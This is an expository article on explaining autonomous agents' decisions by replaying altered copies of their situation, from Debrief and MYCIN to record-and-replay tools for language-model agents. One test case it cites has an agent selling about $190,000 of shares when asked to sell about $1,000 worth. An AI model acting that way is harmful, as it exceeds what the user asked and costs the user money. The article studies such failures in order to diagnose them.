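# Explaining an Autonomous Agent's Decisions by Replaying Variants of the Situation

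## What it means to explain a decision by replaying it

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions over time, such as a simulated pilot or a language model working through a task with software tools. People who test such agents, train with them or depend on them often need to know why an agent did what it did. One way to find out is to experiment on the agent afterwards. The experimenter restores everything the agent could use at the moment of the decision (its *situation*), changes one element, runs the agent's own decision process again, and checks whether the decision changes. Running the process again is a *replay*, and an altered copy of the situation is a *variant*. W. Lewis Johnson described Debrief, an early and unusually complete system of this kind, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994).

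Debrief worked with TacAir-Soar, a program that flew fighter aircraft in military battlefield simulations. In Johnson's example, the fighter is on combat air patrol, flying a loop and scanning for enemy aircraft. An unknown aircraft, or "bogey", appears on its radar. An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace and passes information to the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys the bogey with a missile and returns to its patrol. Human pilots are debriefed after each mission, when they recount the engagement and justify their decisions and their reading of the situation. Debrief had the simulated pilot do the same.

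The user picks a type of question in a window and points to the event it concerns. When asked to describe the whole mission, Debrief lists short first-person statements, including "I selected a missile" and "I started using my weapons". The user points to the statement about weapons and asks for an explanation. Debrief first replies that the pilot had already selected its intercept geometry, meaning the path along which to approach the bogey. It also gives other conditions it stored for this decision: the bogey was known to be hostile and was the primary threat, the fighter had contact with it, and the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief adds that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to decrease the distance. Most of these reasons are earlier judgements by the pilot, so the user can ask about them too. If the user points to the statement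 about the rules of engagement, Debrief gives the grounds for that belief: the bogey was hostile, the fighter had identified it by electronic means, and the E2C had confirmed the identification.

### Why printed rules disappointed their users

TacAir-Soar ran on if-then rules, and the obvious way to explain a rule-based program is to show the user which rules it applied. The best-known attempt was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, the feature began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP. The group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) thought that printing a rule or its translation could be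 enough of an explanation if the rules adequately showed why the program had acted. In one of their sessions, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program displays the rule it is trying to apply, under which an infection from outside the hospital, given three facts already established about the organism, would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. When the user types WHY again, the program displays its larger goal of identifying the organism.

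When the project later surveyed 200 physicians, they ranked good explanation first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. Printed rules often failed to provide it, partly because they were cluttered. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces a trace from a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. In the trace, the program checks a patient's thyroid function by adding the thyroid condition to one list, removing it from another, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding the condition to a third list. The list operations are record-keeping that the computer needs and a physician does not. The one thing the physician would want to know, that the program is about to lower the dose, is only implied in the trace.

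Removing the clutter would still have left the reasons missing. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses the MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule leaves this out because the program prescribes just as well without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The order of MYCIN's questions often had no medical explanation either. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so often it asked a question first only because of a rule's number. MYCIN also didn't keep track of the conversation, and its developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already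 knew.

The clutter is much worse for a simulated pilot, because more than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run. Swartout's remedy was to have an automatic programmer derive the medical program from stated facts and principles, and to answer questions from the record of that derivation. Johnson doubted that this kind of approach would work for pilots, because researchers had not yet settled how to represent a pilot's knowledge and strategies, and the agent had to combine perception, planning, geometric reasoning and much else under severe time limits. With replay, the agent's designers need not write down why each rule is there, and Debrief does not need a complete trace of rule firings, as long as the decision process can run again on a restored situation.

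### The basic test

Let *s* be the situation and *D* the agent's decision process, which takes a situation and yields a decision. The recorded decision is *D*(*s*) = *a*. A *factor* is any element of *s* that the experimenter can change separately, such as the belief that the bogey is hostile. Write *s*₋ᵢ for the variant of *s* with factor *i* removed. Then:

> Factor *i* is critical for decision *a* in situation *s* when *D*(*s*₋ᵢ) ≠ *a*.

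This is Johnson's definition in symbols. He counted a factor as critical if the decision process would have had a different outcome without it. The test extends easily to variants that change a factor's value instead of removing it, such as replacing a hostile aircraft with a friendly one.

In the fighter's case, *a* is the decision to employ weapons. Without the belief that the bogey is hostile, the process selects something else, so that belief is critical. If the record also contains the time of day, and removing it doesn't change the decision, then the time of day is not critical and the explanation can omit it. Debrief tests each element of the recorded situation this way, one at a time.

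Whether a factor is critical depends on the situation. If the fighter had not yet chosen an intercept path, it would not have started using its weapons anyway, so removing the belief that the bogey was hostile might have changed nothing. The test also shows what the agent's decision depended on, even if the agent's beliefs were false. If the E2C had been mistaken, the belief that the bogey was hostile would still have been critical, and citing it would still have correctly explained why the pilot fired.

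The most useful finding from a replay can be that a factor did not affect the decision. In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) imagine a simulated rifleman that, because of a programming error, never checks its rules of engagement before firing. Someone who can only watch the simulation has to keep running it until the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it. Core and colleagues would rather question the rifleman about a single shot, and replay is one way to do that. An investigator can take any shot, even a legitimate one, withdraw the permission to fire, and run the decision again. If the rifleman still shoots, the investigator has found the error without waiting for an illegitimate shot.

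### What it depended on, what else it might have done, what it was for

"Why did you start using your weapons?" can be a question about which features of the situation the decision depended on, and the set of critical factors answers it. It can also be a question about what the pilot would have done otherwise. The same replays answer this without extra runs, because a run that does not produce *a* produces some other decision. If *D*(*s*₋ᵢ) = *b*, then *b* is what the agent would have done without factor *i*. For example, the fighter might have flown toward the bogey. Removing a different factor may lead to a different decision, so there may be no single alternative. The user may also be interested in an alternative other than *b*. Somebody who asks "why did you fire instead of turning away?" already has a specific other decision in mind, called a *foil*, and needs to see a variant in which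 the pilot does turn away.

Someone may also ask what a decision is for, and replay may not be able to answer that. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) gives an example from Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. When a platoon clears a building, the program makes it secure the perimeter before the assault. If a trainee asks why the perimeter comes first, the system cannot answer, because its task knowledge contains the sequence but not the reason for it. Core and colleagues describe a similar routine in which a soldier throws a grenade into a room before the team enters. Replaying that decision would presumably show that the throw depends on the team being in position outside the door, which would not tell a trainee what the grenade is for.

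Replaying cannot reveal the purpose in these cases because the designer never represented it in the agent. If an agent does represent its goals, an experimenter can remove one, such as "protect the airfield", like any other factor in the situation and see whether the pilot still intercepts. Van Lent and colleagues favoured going further, with a planner that works out the behaviour from the basic principles of the domain. The program could then answer the deeper "why" questions by retracing how it had arrived at the behaviour.

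### Soar, and the systems that followed Debrief

Debrief and the pilot it explained were both built in Soar, a general architecture for problem-solving programs that also serves as a theory of human cognition. A Soar program stores its current representation of a problem in a *state*, a set of attributes with values, such as a bogey whose intention is "known hostile". It proceeds by selecting and applying *operators*, which are units of action or inference, such as starting to employ weapons. Soar's if-then rules, called *productions*, do all the processing by proposing operators and carrying them out. When the program cannot proceed directly, it reaches an *impasse*, and Soar creates a *subgoal* to work out what to do. Soar saves the subgoal's result as a new production, called a *chunk*, which supplies that result immediately in similar cases. Debrief uses chunks to store what it has learned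 from its replays.

Soar also makes experiments necessary, because a Soar program cannot inspect its own productions. This restriction is deliberate and reflects how hard it is for people to examine how their own memory works. Debrief therefore cannot look up the conditions under which the pilot employs weapons. It has to run the pilot's decision process in one situation after another and observe what that process selects.

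Researchers disagree about how far the method depends on Soar. Johnson held that the techniques took advantage of Soar's features but were not specific to it. Van Lent and colleagues replied, in effect, that a system relying on chunking and other Soar mechanisms was not directly applicable to anything built differently. Both have a point. Debrief uses chunking to remember situations and avoid repeating work, so another architecture would need a substitute. The test itself needs only a situation that can be copied and a decision process that can run without interacting with the outside world.

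Debrief's immediate successor was the explanation system in Full Spectrum Command. Core and colleagues name the two systems among the first of their kind for simulations, and they credit van Lent and colleagues with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence". In the review after a mission, an officer could click on any friendly soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, losses and ammunition. The system looked up the answers in a log, an idea its developers took partly from Debrief, but unlike Debrief it ran no "what if" simulations. It could report that a platoon was clearing a building, but it could not test what would have made the platoon do something else. Early versions also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those questions, partly to keep officers' attention on their platoons and partly because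 the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The second reason is fairly good evidence that the explanations were working.

Replay poses different problems for different kinds of agent. A rule-based agent like TacAir-Soar is the easiest case because its situation already consists of separate, named facts, and removing one is a well-defined operation. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, so replaying it means solving the problem again. The experimenter can alter its goals directly, but the replay may return a different plan that is just as good, and the experimenter must then decide whether that counts as a different decision. A trained policy, typically a neural network that maps observations to actions, is quick to run again. However, its input may be an image or a long list of numbers in which nothing corresponds neatly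 to "the aircraft is hostile", and the network needs a complete input, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for any part removed. A language-model agent's situation is mostly text, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. Sentences are easy to delete, and the reasons in them are often legible. But the model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can make different decisions in the same situation, and the files and web pages it consulted may have changed since the original run.

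## Recording a situation and restoring it

By the time someone asks about a decision, the agent's working memory describes a different situation. The fighter, for example, has destroyed the bogey and gone back to its patrol. Replay therefore depends on what the agent saved during the mission and how accurately it can rebuild the original situation afterwards.

### How Debrief remembers a mission

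With Debrief, the agent's developer decides what to save by writing a specification of the agent's working memory. It lists the attributes relevant to explanation, the number and type of values each can take, and how those values may change. The developer also marks the operators that carry out decisions people may want explained. The developer does not specify which attributes matter to which decision, because Johnson designed Debrief to find that out through replays.

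Each time the pilot applies a marked operator during the mission, Debrief adds the event to a list and records every attribute value that has changed since the last recorded event. It then builds chunks that tie those values to the event. After that, it can delete the record of the changes from working memory.

Getting the values back is difficult because a Soar program can run its rules but cannot read them. As *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (Rosenbloom and Aasman, 1990) explains, Soar builds a chunk's conditions from whatever the program consulted while it worked out the result. If the pilot memorised "the bogey is hostile" by copying it from working memory, that fact would become a condition of the new chunk, and the chunk could retrieve the fact only when it was already present. Data chunking avoids this by reassembling the fact from parts the program already has,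 so that the original never enters the conditions.

Debrief recalls a state similarly. Given an event, it proposes possible values for each attribute, and the chunks from the mission fire to select the value that went with that event. Debrief assembles the selected values into a copy of the state. It saves the copy as a chunk too, so it can recall the state immediately when asked about the same event again.

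A typical run creates several hundred of these memory chunks, whereas a complete trace would have to record more than 6,000 rule firings. Soar had already handled memories of hundreds of thousands of chunks, so Johnson expected little difficulty with more complex agents. The number of chunks stays low because Debrief saves states only at operators the developer has marked, and saves only the attributes the developer has specified. Those choices also limit the explanations. If the pilot's decision depended on an attribute the developer left out, Debrief cannot restore or remove that attribute, so it will never report it as critical.

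### Checking that the decision recurs

Before Debrief changes anything, it replays the decision in the restored state and checks whether *D*(*ŝ*) = *a*, where *ŝ* is the restored copy of the situation *s*. Without this check, a different decision in a variant might be due to a bad copy rather than to the missing factor.

To check the weapons decision, Debrief gives the recalled state to a fresh instance of the part of the pilot's program that handles intercepts. It disconnects this instance from the simulator's sensors and controls, lets it run, and monitors which operators it selects. The first operator it selects starts employing weapons, so the check succeeds and the run ends. In other cases the pilot may have to draw a conclusion before it acts. Debrief therefore sorts operators into perceptions, conclusions and actions, and when checking an action, it lets the run continue until the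 pilot selects one. If that action is not the recorded one, Debrief reports what the pilot chose instead.

The check can fail because Debrief saved the state too late. Debrief records changes only after the pilot has selected an operator, and by then the operator may have altered the state. For example, one operator concludes that the rules of engagement allow an attack. Once it has run, the state contains that belief, and a pilot that already holds the belief has no reason to draw the conclusion again. To fix this, Debrief recalls the state just before the saved one and looks for a combination of the two in which the pilot does select the operator. Here, the combination has to leave out the new belief. If Debrief had to remove a belief to make an operator applicable, that operator must have produced the belief, and Debrief uses this to explain where the pilot's beliefs came from.

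A blend of the two states is still a guess about the past. If they differ in *n* attributes, there are 2ⁿ ways to combine them, and more than one may reproduce the decision. A restored state can also pass the check without being accurate. For example, a state with the wrong altitude would pass if the pilot would have fired at either altitude. The check mainly catches errors that affect the decision, which are the ones that would distort the explanation most.

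### What to save for other kinds of agent

For trained agents in simulated worlds, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, set out what makes a run repeatable. At step *t* the world has a state *w*ₜ and the agent has a memory *m*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, updates its memory and takes an action *a*ₜ, which changes the world. Chance can enter at any of these points, so the researchers draw all of it from a single random seed *ω*, a number that fixes every random choice in the run:

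> *w*ₜ = *W*(*w*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *ω*)  and  *o*ₜ = *O*(*w*ₜ, *ω*)
>
> *m*ₜ = *M*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *ω*)  and  *a*ₜ = *A*(*m*ₜ, *ω*)

An experimenter who has the seed, both states and the four functions can rewind to any step and get the same continuation every time, or change something and start a new branch. *M* and *A* together make up the agent's policy. If other agents share the world, the experimenter needs their memories and policies too.

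One of their experiments shows why restoring an agent's internal memory is not enough. In a maze, the type of floor at the start of a corridor indicates which end holds the reward, but the agent can no longer see that floor when it has to turn. Two agents solved the maze almost every time, although one had no internal memory. That agent kept to one side of the corridor or the other, depending on the floor, and used its position to decide which way to turn. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall midway, the agent with a memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The other reached it in 11% of runs when the reward was on the left and in fewer than 1% when it was on the right. Restoring the agent without a memory in slightly the wrong place would therefore have lost the information it needed to choose a direction.

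A language-model agent bases its decisions on the text it receives. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for finding which step caused an agent's failure. It defines the state at each step as the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the full message history, including the results of earlier tool calls. To replay the decision, an experimenter also needs the exact model version and its settings.

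Several recent systems collect this material by recording the traffic between the agent's program and everything unpredictable around it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses which component runs next. It can then play back the whole run from the record without calling the model. Full playback reproduces the run exactly, but it cannot explain a decision because the model never makes the decision again. Explaining a decision requires what the paper calls cut-point replay, which takes some results from the record and runs the other steps live.

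Chawla and Koul used it to test repairs to an agent's code. They made 192 small, deliberate changes to the code of tools meant to block unsafe actions. Pure playback, which took every tool result from the record, detected none of the changes because the tools never ran. When the tools ran live, the tests detected 51. Of the 141 undetected changes, most could not have made a difference on the recorded inputs, and none let the unsafe action through.

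Recordings can also omit information that affects the outcome, since the output of a tool that reads a clock or a database depends on more than the recorded input. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with a strict replay mode that fails when a component has read the clock, and identifies the event responsible. Chawla and Koul's recorder sensibly removes passwords and personal data before storing anything, but the experimenter then cannot restore a removed value that influenced the decision.

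The model's own reasoning is harder to handle. Some models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this becomes part of the history for later steps. According to *Resampling & Replay*, Dreadnode's manual for a tool that reruns agents, Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to its Claude models' reasoning and rejects requests that contain edited reasoning. An experimenter can therefore restore the reasoning but not alter it. Anthropic has since added a check, on Claude Fable 5.1, that nothing *before* a block of reasoning has changed, which could make it hard to edit an early message and keep the reasoning that followed it.

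### Why a model may not repeat itself

Even with a perfect record, a language model may decide differently the second time. One reason is that models are deliberately set up to pick each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token and so should repeat itself exactly, but hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, often don't.

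*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) identifies changing server load as the main reason the same request can produce different outputs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities as the load changes. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is most probable, and everything after it may change as well.

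The AI company tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Few people who investigate an agent can make this change, because the provider controls the server. Some providers no longer offer a temperature setting either. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

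Running a model on one's own machine makes its outputs easier to reproduce, though perhaps not completely. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, repeated its outputs exactly. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports that only 100 of 180 repeated pairs of outputs from local models at temperature 0 were identical. Yet when the researchers reran one whole experiment, all 80 of its runs came out exactly as before, even with different graphics software. They suspect that the output depended on where in a run the model received a prompt, and not on chance. If so, restoring a single decision and running it alone may give a different answer from repeating the entire run.

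Shah responds by measuring how faithful the replay is with an *action-match rate*, which is how often replaying the unaltered situation produces the recorded action. This is a graded version of Debrief's check. If an agent that issued a refund does so again in 19 of 20 replays, the restored situation reproduces the refund well. If it does so in only 11 of 20, a single variant without a refund is very weak evidence that the factor removed in that variant mattered.

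How often repeated runs match depends on what counts as a match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared repeated runs of agents on invented financial tasks. In one task, the agent investigated a data problem and then chose to repair it, escalate it or quarantine the data. With Claude Sonnet 4 at its default temperature, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only one had also called the tool that alerts a human. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer. An experimenter should therefore decide what the question is about before counting matches. The order of the lookups may not matter for "why did you quarantine this record?", but "why did you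 alert a human?" requires comparing tool calls, because the final label doesn't show whether the agent sent an alert.

Restoring the lead-up from a record makes behaviour more repeatable. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs by teams of language-model agents on web tasks and tried to reproduce each failure three times at temperature 0. Restarting the task reproduced the failure in 68% of attempts, while restoring everything before the faulty step and running live from there reproduced it in 81%. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when only two or three steps came from the record, and about 26 points when at least nine did. The restored steps always matched the originals exactly, so when a failure did not recur, the cause lay in what happened afterwards, apart from some errors by the language model that judged whether failures had recurred.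 On one task, three attempts with identical histories gave three different answers without using any tools in between, so the differences must have come from the model.

### Tools that act on the world

Debrief could replay decisions freely because its copy of the pilot had no connection to the simulated aircraft. A language-model agent's tools may send money or delete files, and a replay that runs them will do so again. In one of Chawla and Koul's test cases, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. A replay of that case should not have a working connection to a stockbroker.

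The tools don't need to run if the question is about a single decision. The experimenter can send the saved request, see which tool call the model chooses, and stop, much as Debrief stops once the pilot has selected an operator. Dreadnode's tool offers this as its cheapest option. Side effects become a problem when the experimenter wants to see what would have happened next.

The usual solution is to *mock* the tools, replacing them with stand-ins that return results without taking any real action. Shah's demonstrations use only mocked tools. Mocks also remove a source of variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs must come from the model. But a stand-in that only repeats saved results has nothing to return when the agent makes a call that was not recorded, which often happens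 in altered situations. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

Dreadnode's tool can also run real tools on a copy of the agent's files, restored to their state at the chosen step. This works well for an agent that mainly reads and writes files, but the tool cannot undo network requests or other changes outside the working folder. Outside services may also respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run.

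### Should the recorder be part of the agent?

Debrief's memory was part of the pilot, and two groups of researchers objected to that in 2006. Core and colleagues wanted an explainer that could work with many simulations, and considered Debrief too specific to the AI system it explained. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, acknowledged that building explanation into the agent gives direct access to its reasoning, but they called Debrief "tightly coupled" to the agent and said it had hindered the agent's performance. They gave no measurements, but the claim is plausible because Debrief's recording rules ran alongside the pilot's own rules during flight.

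Johnson, however, described Debrief as domain-independent. To use it with a new problem solver, a developer had to supply only the memory specification and the list of marked operators. There were plans to add it to an assistant for the people who operate NASA's ground tracking stations. The two positions are compatible, because Johnson meant that Debrief could move to a new subject, while Core and colleagues meant that it could not easily move to a different kind of AI system.

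Both groups built external explainers instead. Taylor and colleagues used a second agent that reconstructs the situation from the first agent's log and combines it with separate descriptions of the agent's design and of air combat. They accepted that the explainer was "a step removed" from the agent's internals. Core and colleagues put logs and descriptions of behaviour into a database. They could import the descriptions automatically if a simulation already represented goals, preconditions and effects. For rule-based agents, someone had to annotate the rules. For ordinary code, someone had to write the descriptions by hand and update them whenever the code changed. One simulated character, a doctor who negotiates with the trainee, used hundreds of Soar rules, and the first version of the explainer covered only the rules about trust.

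This approach is portable, but it loses the main advantage of replay, which is running the agent's actual code. If somebody had described the faulty rifleman as checking its rules of engagement, an external explainer would repeat the description and hide the error.

In a language-model agent, the model receives its whole situation as a request, so a recorder outside the agent can save the request and later send it to the same model again. Luan and colleagues recorded agents built with three different frameworks without changing the agents' logic, although each framework needed its own connection. Recording hardly slows an agent any more. Chawla and Koul's recorder adds about 23 microseconds per step, while a call to the small model they timed took around three seconds.

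### When nobody can run the agent again

Replay is not always possible. Déletang and colleagues mention agents that act in the real world, where no realistic simulation exists, and proprietary systems that outsiders cannot run freely. Providers also withdraw hosted models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives June 15, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Khatchadourian tested. The records of those runs survive, but nobody can replay the saved situations with that model through Anthropic's service any more.

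When an agent cannot be rerun, Déletang and colleagues reason from similar agents. In their example, an analyst watches an unknown agent once. One of two gates is open, and the agent goes through it and takes a red reward rather than a green one. The analyst wants to know which reward it would have taken if the other gate had been open. The researchers trained two substitutes, one to prefer red and one to prefer green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either kind. From the one observation, they calculated a probability of 0.996 that it was the red-preferring kind and a probability of 0.992 that it would also have taken red behind the other gate.

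That precision depends on the assumption that only two kinds of agent exist. If the analyst had allowed for a third kind, which takes red behind one gate and green behind the other, a single observation could not have ruled it out, and the answer would have been much less certain. Déletang and colleagues accept that nobody can verify such a conclusion by experiment, and that the question has no meaningful answer without a suitable population of similar agents. For a retired language model, the obvious substitute is a newer model from the same company, but the company may have trained it specifically to stop making the kind of decision the investigator wants to explain.

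## Removing factors one at a time

Once the restored state has reproduced the recorded decision, Debrief starts removing factors from it. Johnson calls each run of the pilot on a recalled or altered state a *mental simulation*. As in the first check, Debrief runs a disconnected instance of the pilot on a copy of the state and tracks which operators it selects. The run ends when the pilot selects either the expected operator or a different one of the same category (perception, conclusion or action). Operators of other categories do not end the run, because otherwise an extra perception or conclusion before the pilot fires would be counted as a different decision.

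The copy gets nothing new from the simulator, so a run shows what the pilot would have decided, not how the fight would have gone. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, set the same limit on soid, a tool for questioning decision software after an accident. In a soid query about a hypothetical situation, nothing outside the agent changes after the moment in question. Outcomes also depend on other drivers and the environment, so a car's choice of action is better evidence of its purpose than the result.

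To find the critical factors, Debrief puts the simulation inside a loop, which begins with the attributes of the whole state:

```
find_critical(object, state, decision):
    for each attribute of object:
        copy the state and remove the attribute from the copy
        result = simulate(copy, decision)
        if result is not decision:
            report the attribute as critical
            save result as an alternative decision
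            if the attribute's value is itself an object:
                find_critical(that object, state, decision)
```

Debrief then analyses the alternative decisions in the same way. In one variant of the weapons decision, the pilot flew toward the bogey to get closer. Debrief can remove attributes from that variant to find which ones the decision to fly closer depended on. It saves the alternative with the state in which the pilot would choose it.

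### Seven simulations for one decision

Explaining the weapons decision took seven simulations of variants. Two showed that the bogey mattered, and five showed which of its attributes mattered. Johnson gives these totals without listing the individual runs.

Removing whole objects first, and then the attributes of only those that matter, helps reduce the number of runs. Suppose a state contains ten objects with ten attributes each. Removing every attribute separately would take 100 runs. If only one object matters, removing each object and then each of that object's attributes takes 20. Debrief also skips any run whose outcome it can already predict from its chunks.

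Debrief can miss a critical attribute because it examines the parts of an object only when the whole object matters, a limitation Johnson does not discuss. For example, the pilot might know that a second aircraft near the bogey is friendly. If Debrief removes the second aircraft altogether, the pilot still fires at the bogey, so Debrief never tests the label "friendly". If it removed only that label, the pilot would face an unidentified aircraft and might investigate it before firing.

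### Explaining what the pilot believed

When a user asks why the pilot thought the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief turns this question about a belief into one about the decision to draw that conclusion. It searches its memory for the nearest earlier state in which the pilot formed the belief and identifies the operator the pilot was applying at the time.

Debrief still has to check that this operator produced the belief. If Debrief had to remove the belief before the operator would run, the operator was responsible. This was the case for ROE-Achieved, the operator for the rules of engagement. If the operator runs with the belief in place, Debrief removes the belief and simulates again. If the belief reappears when the pilot applies the operator, Johnson calls the operator "probably responsible".

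Debrief then repeats the same loop, removing attributes from the state in which ROE-Achieved ran and testing which removals stop the pilot from selecting it. This produces the three grounds it gives for the belief. If the user keeps asking about each ground in turn, the chain presumably ends with something the pilot perceived.

### When removing a fact causes trouble

A pilot can restore what Debrief deletes. Suppose Debrief removes the belief that the rules of engagement allow an attack but leaves the facts that support it. The pilot draws the conclusion again. A run that tests an action does not end when the pilot reaches a conclusion, so the pilot goes on to use its weapons as before, and the belief looks irrelevant. Johnson reports that deleted attributes often come back this way, so Debrief has to check for them.

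He does not say what Debrief does when it detects one. An experimenter could block the pilot from drawing the conclusion again, which would test whether firing depends on the belief. Letting the pilot draw it again would test whether the pilot would still have fired if it had merely forgotten the belief for a moment. Someone who asks for the pilot's reasons almost certainly wants the test that blocks the conclusion.

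Removing a fact can also break the program. The resulting variant may contain a state that could never arise in flight, such as a missile selected for a target that does not exist, and the pilot may reach an impasse it cannot get past. Soar programs also reach impasses often during normal operation, so Debrief has to distinguish the two kinds. If it counted every failure to fire as a different decision, it would report anything the program needs in order to run as a reason for firing.

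The third fault is that Debrief may miss a factor when a decision depends on something being absent. When Soar builds a chunk, it cannot always trace a result back through a condition such as "there is no friendly aircraft nearby", so Debrief may not detect that the pilot fired partly because of that absence. Soar developers work around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown" for missing information, and Johnson points out that this also lets Debrief find the factor.

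Recording absences explicitly is useful well beyond Soar, because a method that works by removing facts can't remove one that is missing. Recording "friendly aircraft nearby: none" gives the experimenter a value to change. But this works only for absences the developer thought to record, and there are always others. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) discusses a program that looks at a brain scan and reports "no tumour". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so a good explanation has to cover all the likely sites. Tools that build an explanation from the highest-ranked pixels have no obvious way to rank them in this case. Knowledge of the subject can shorten the explanation. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than that size, is enough to rule one out.

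### When either of two reasons would do

Suppose the pilot has two good reasons for the same decision. Johnson does not discuss this case, but his definition determines what Debrief would find. In his own example, Debrief gives both the electronic identification and the E2C's confirmation as grounds for allowing an attack. Both are therefore critical, and the pilot would not have reached the conclusion without either of them. An imaginary pilot with a looser rule might accept either one:

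| Electronic identification | E2C confirmation | Pilot that needs both | Pilot that needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | attack allowed | attack allowed |
| removed | present | not allowed | attack allowed |
| present | removed | not allowed | attack allowed |
| removed | removed | not allowed | not allowed |

Removing one factor at a time tests only the two middle rows. For the pilot that needs both factors, it finds both but doesn't show how much each contributed. For the pilot that needs only one, it finds neither, so the extra evidence makes the explanation worse. The explanation would leave out identification entirely, although this pilot would never attack an unidentified aircraft.

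Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the same error with the expression "1 OR 1". Hide the first 1, and anyone who knows logic can still say that the result is 1. The same happens if you hide the second. Testing one value at a time therefore leads to the conclusion that neither matters. They found this flaw in both of the other general methods they knew of for explaining a classifier's predictions. (A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories.)

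Debrief removes whole objects, which partly protects it from missing redundant factors. If both identifications are attributes of the bogey, removing the bogey removes both and changes the decision, while removing the attributes one at a time changes nothing. When an object matters but none of its attributes does individually, some of those attributes are probably redundant, and an experimenter could look for that pattern. But if the two identifications are in different parts of the state, nothing in the results reveals them.

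### Removing factors together

The obvious remedy is to remove more than one factor at a time. Suppose the pilot with the looser rule has one more requirement, so that it attacks only if it has radar contact (*C*) and either an electronic identification (*E*) or a report from the E2C (*R*). In the recorded situation it has all three. The pilot attacks in three of the eight possible combinations of these factors: with all three, with only *C* and *E*, and with only *C* and *R*.

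Removing a single factor stops the attack only if that factor is *C*. Removing *E* and *R* together also stops it. Removing *C* and *E* together does too, but this adds nothing because removing *C* is enough. The useful results are therefore the *minimal* sets, which contain no smaller set whose removal also stops the attack.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define three kinds of set. In the terms of replay:

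- A set of factors is **necessary** if removing it, and leaving everything else, changes the decision. The minimal necessary sets here are {*C*} and {*E*, *R*}.
- A set is **sufficient** if keeping it, and removing everything else, preserves the decision. The minimal sufficient sets are {*C*, *E*} and {*C*, *R*}.
- A set is **complete** if it is both. {*C*, *E*} is complete, since the pilot attacks with those two factors alone and does not attack with *R* alone. So is {*C*, *R*}.

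For this pilot, the necessary and sufficient sets express the same rule in two ways. The necessary sets show that the pilot needs contact and at least one identification. The sufficient sets show that contact plus either the electronic identification or the report is enough.

An agent that has to give a short answer could mention just one sufficient set: "I had contact, and the E2C reported that the aircraft was hostile." This is true, but it may leave the user thinking that the pilot would have held fire without the report. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern observe that a program may recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur, yet most explanation tools show only one of these. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that deciding whether a second explanation exists, given the first, is NP-hard,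 so no known method is fast in every case.

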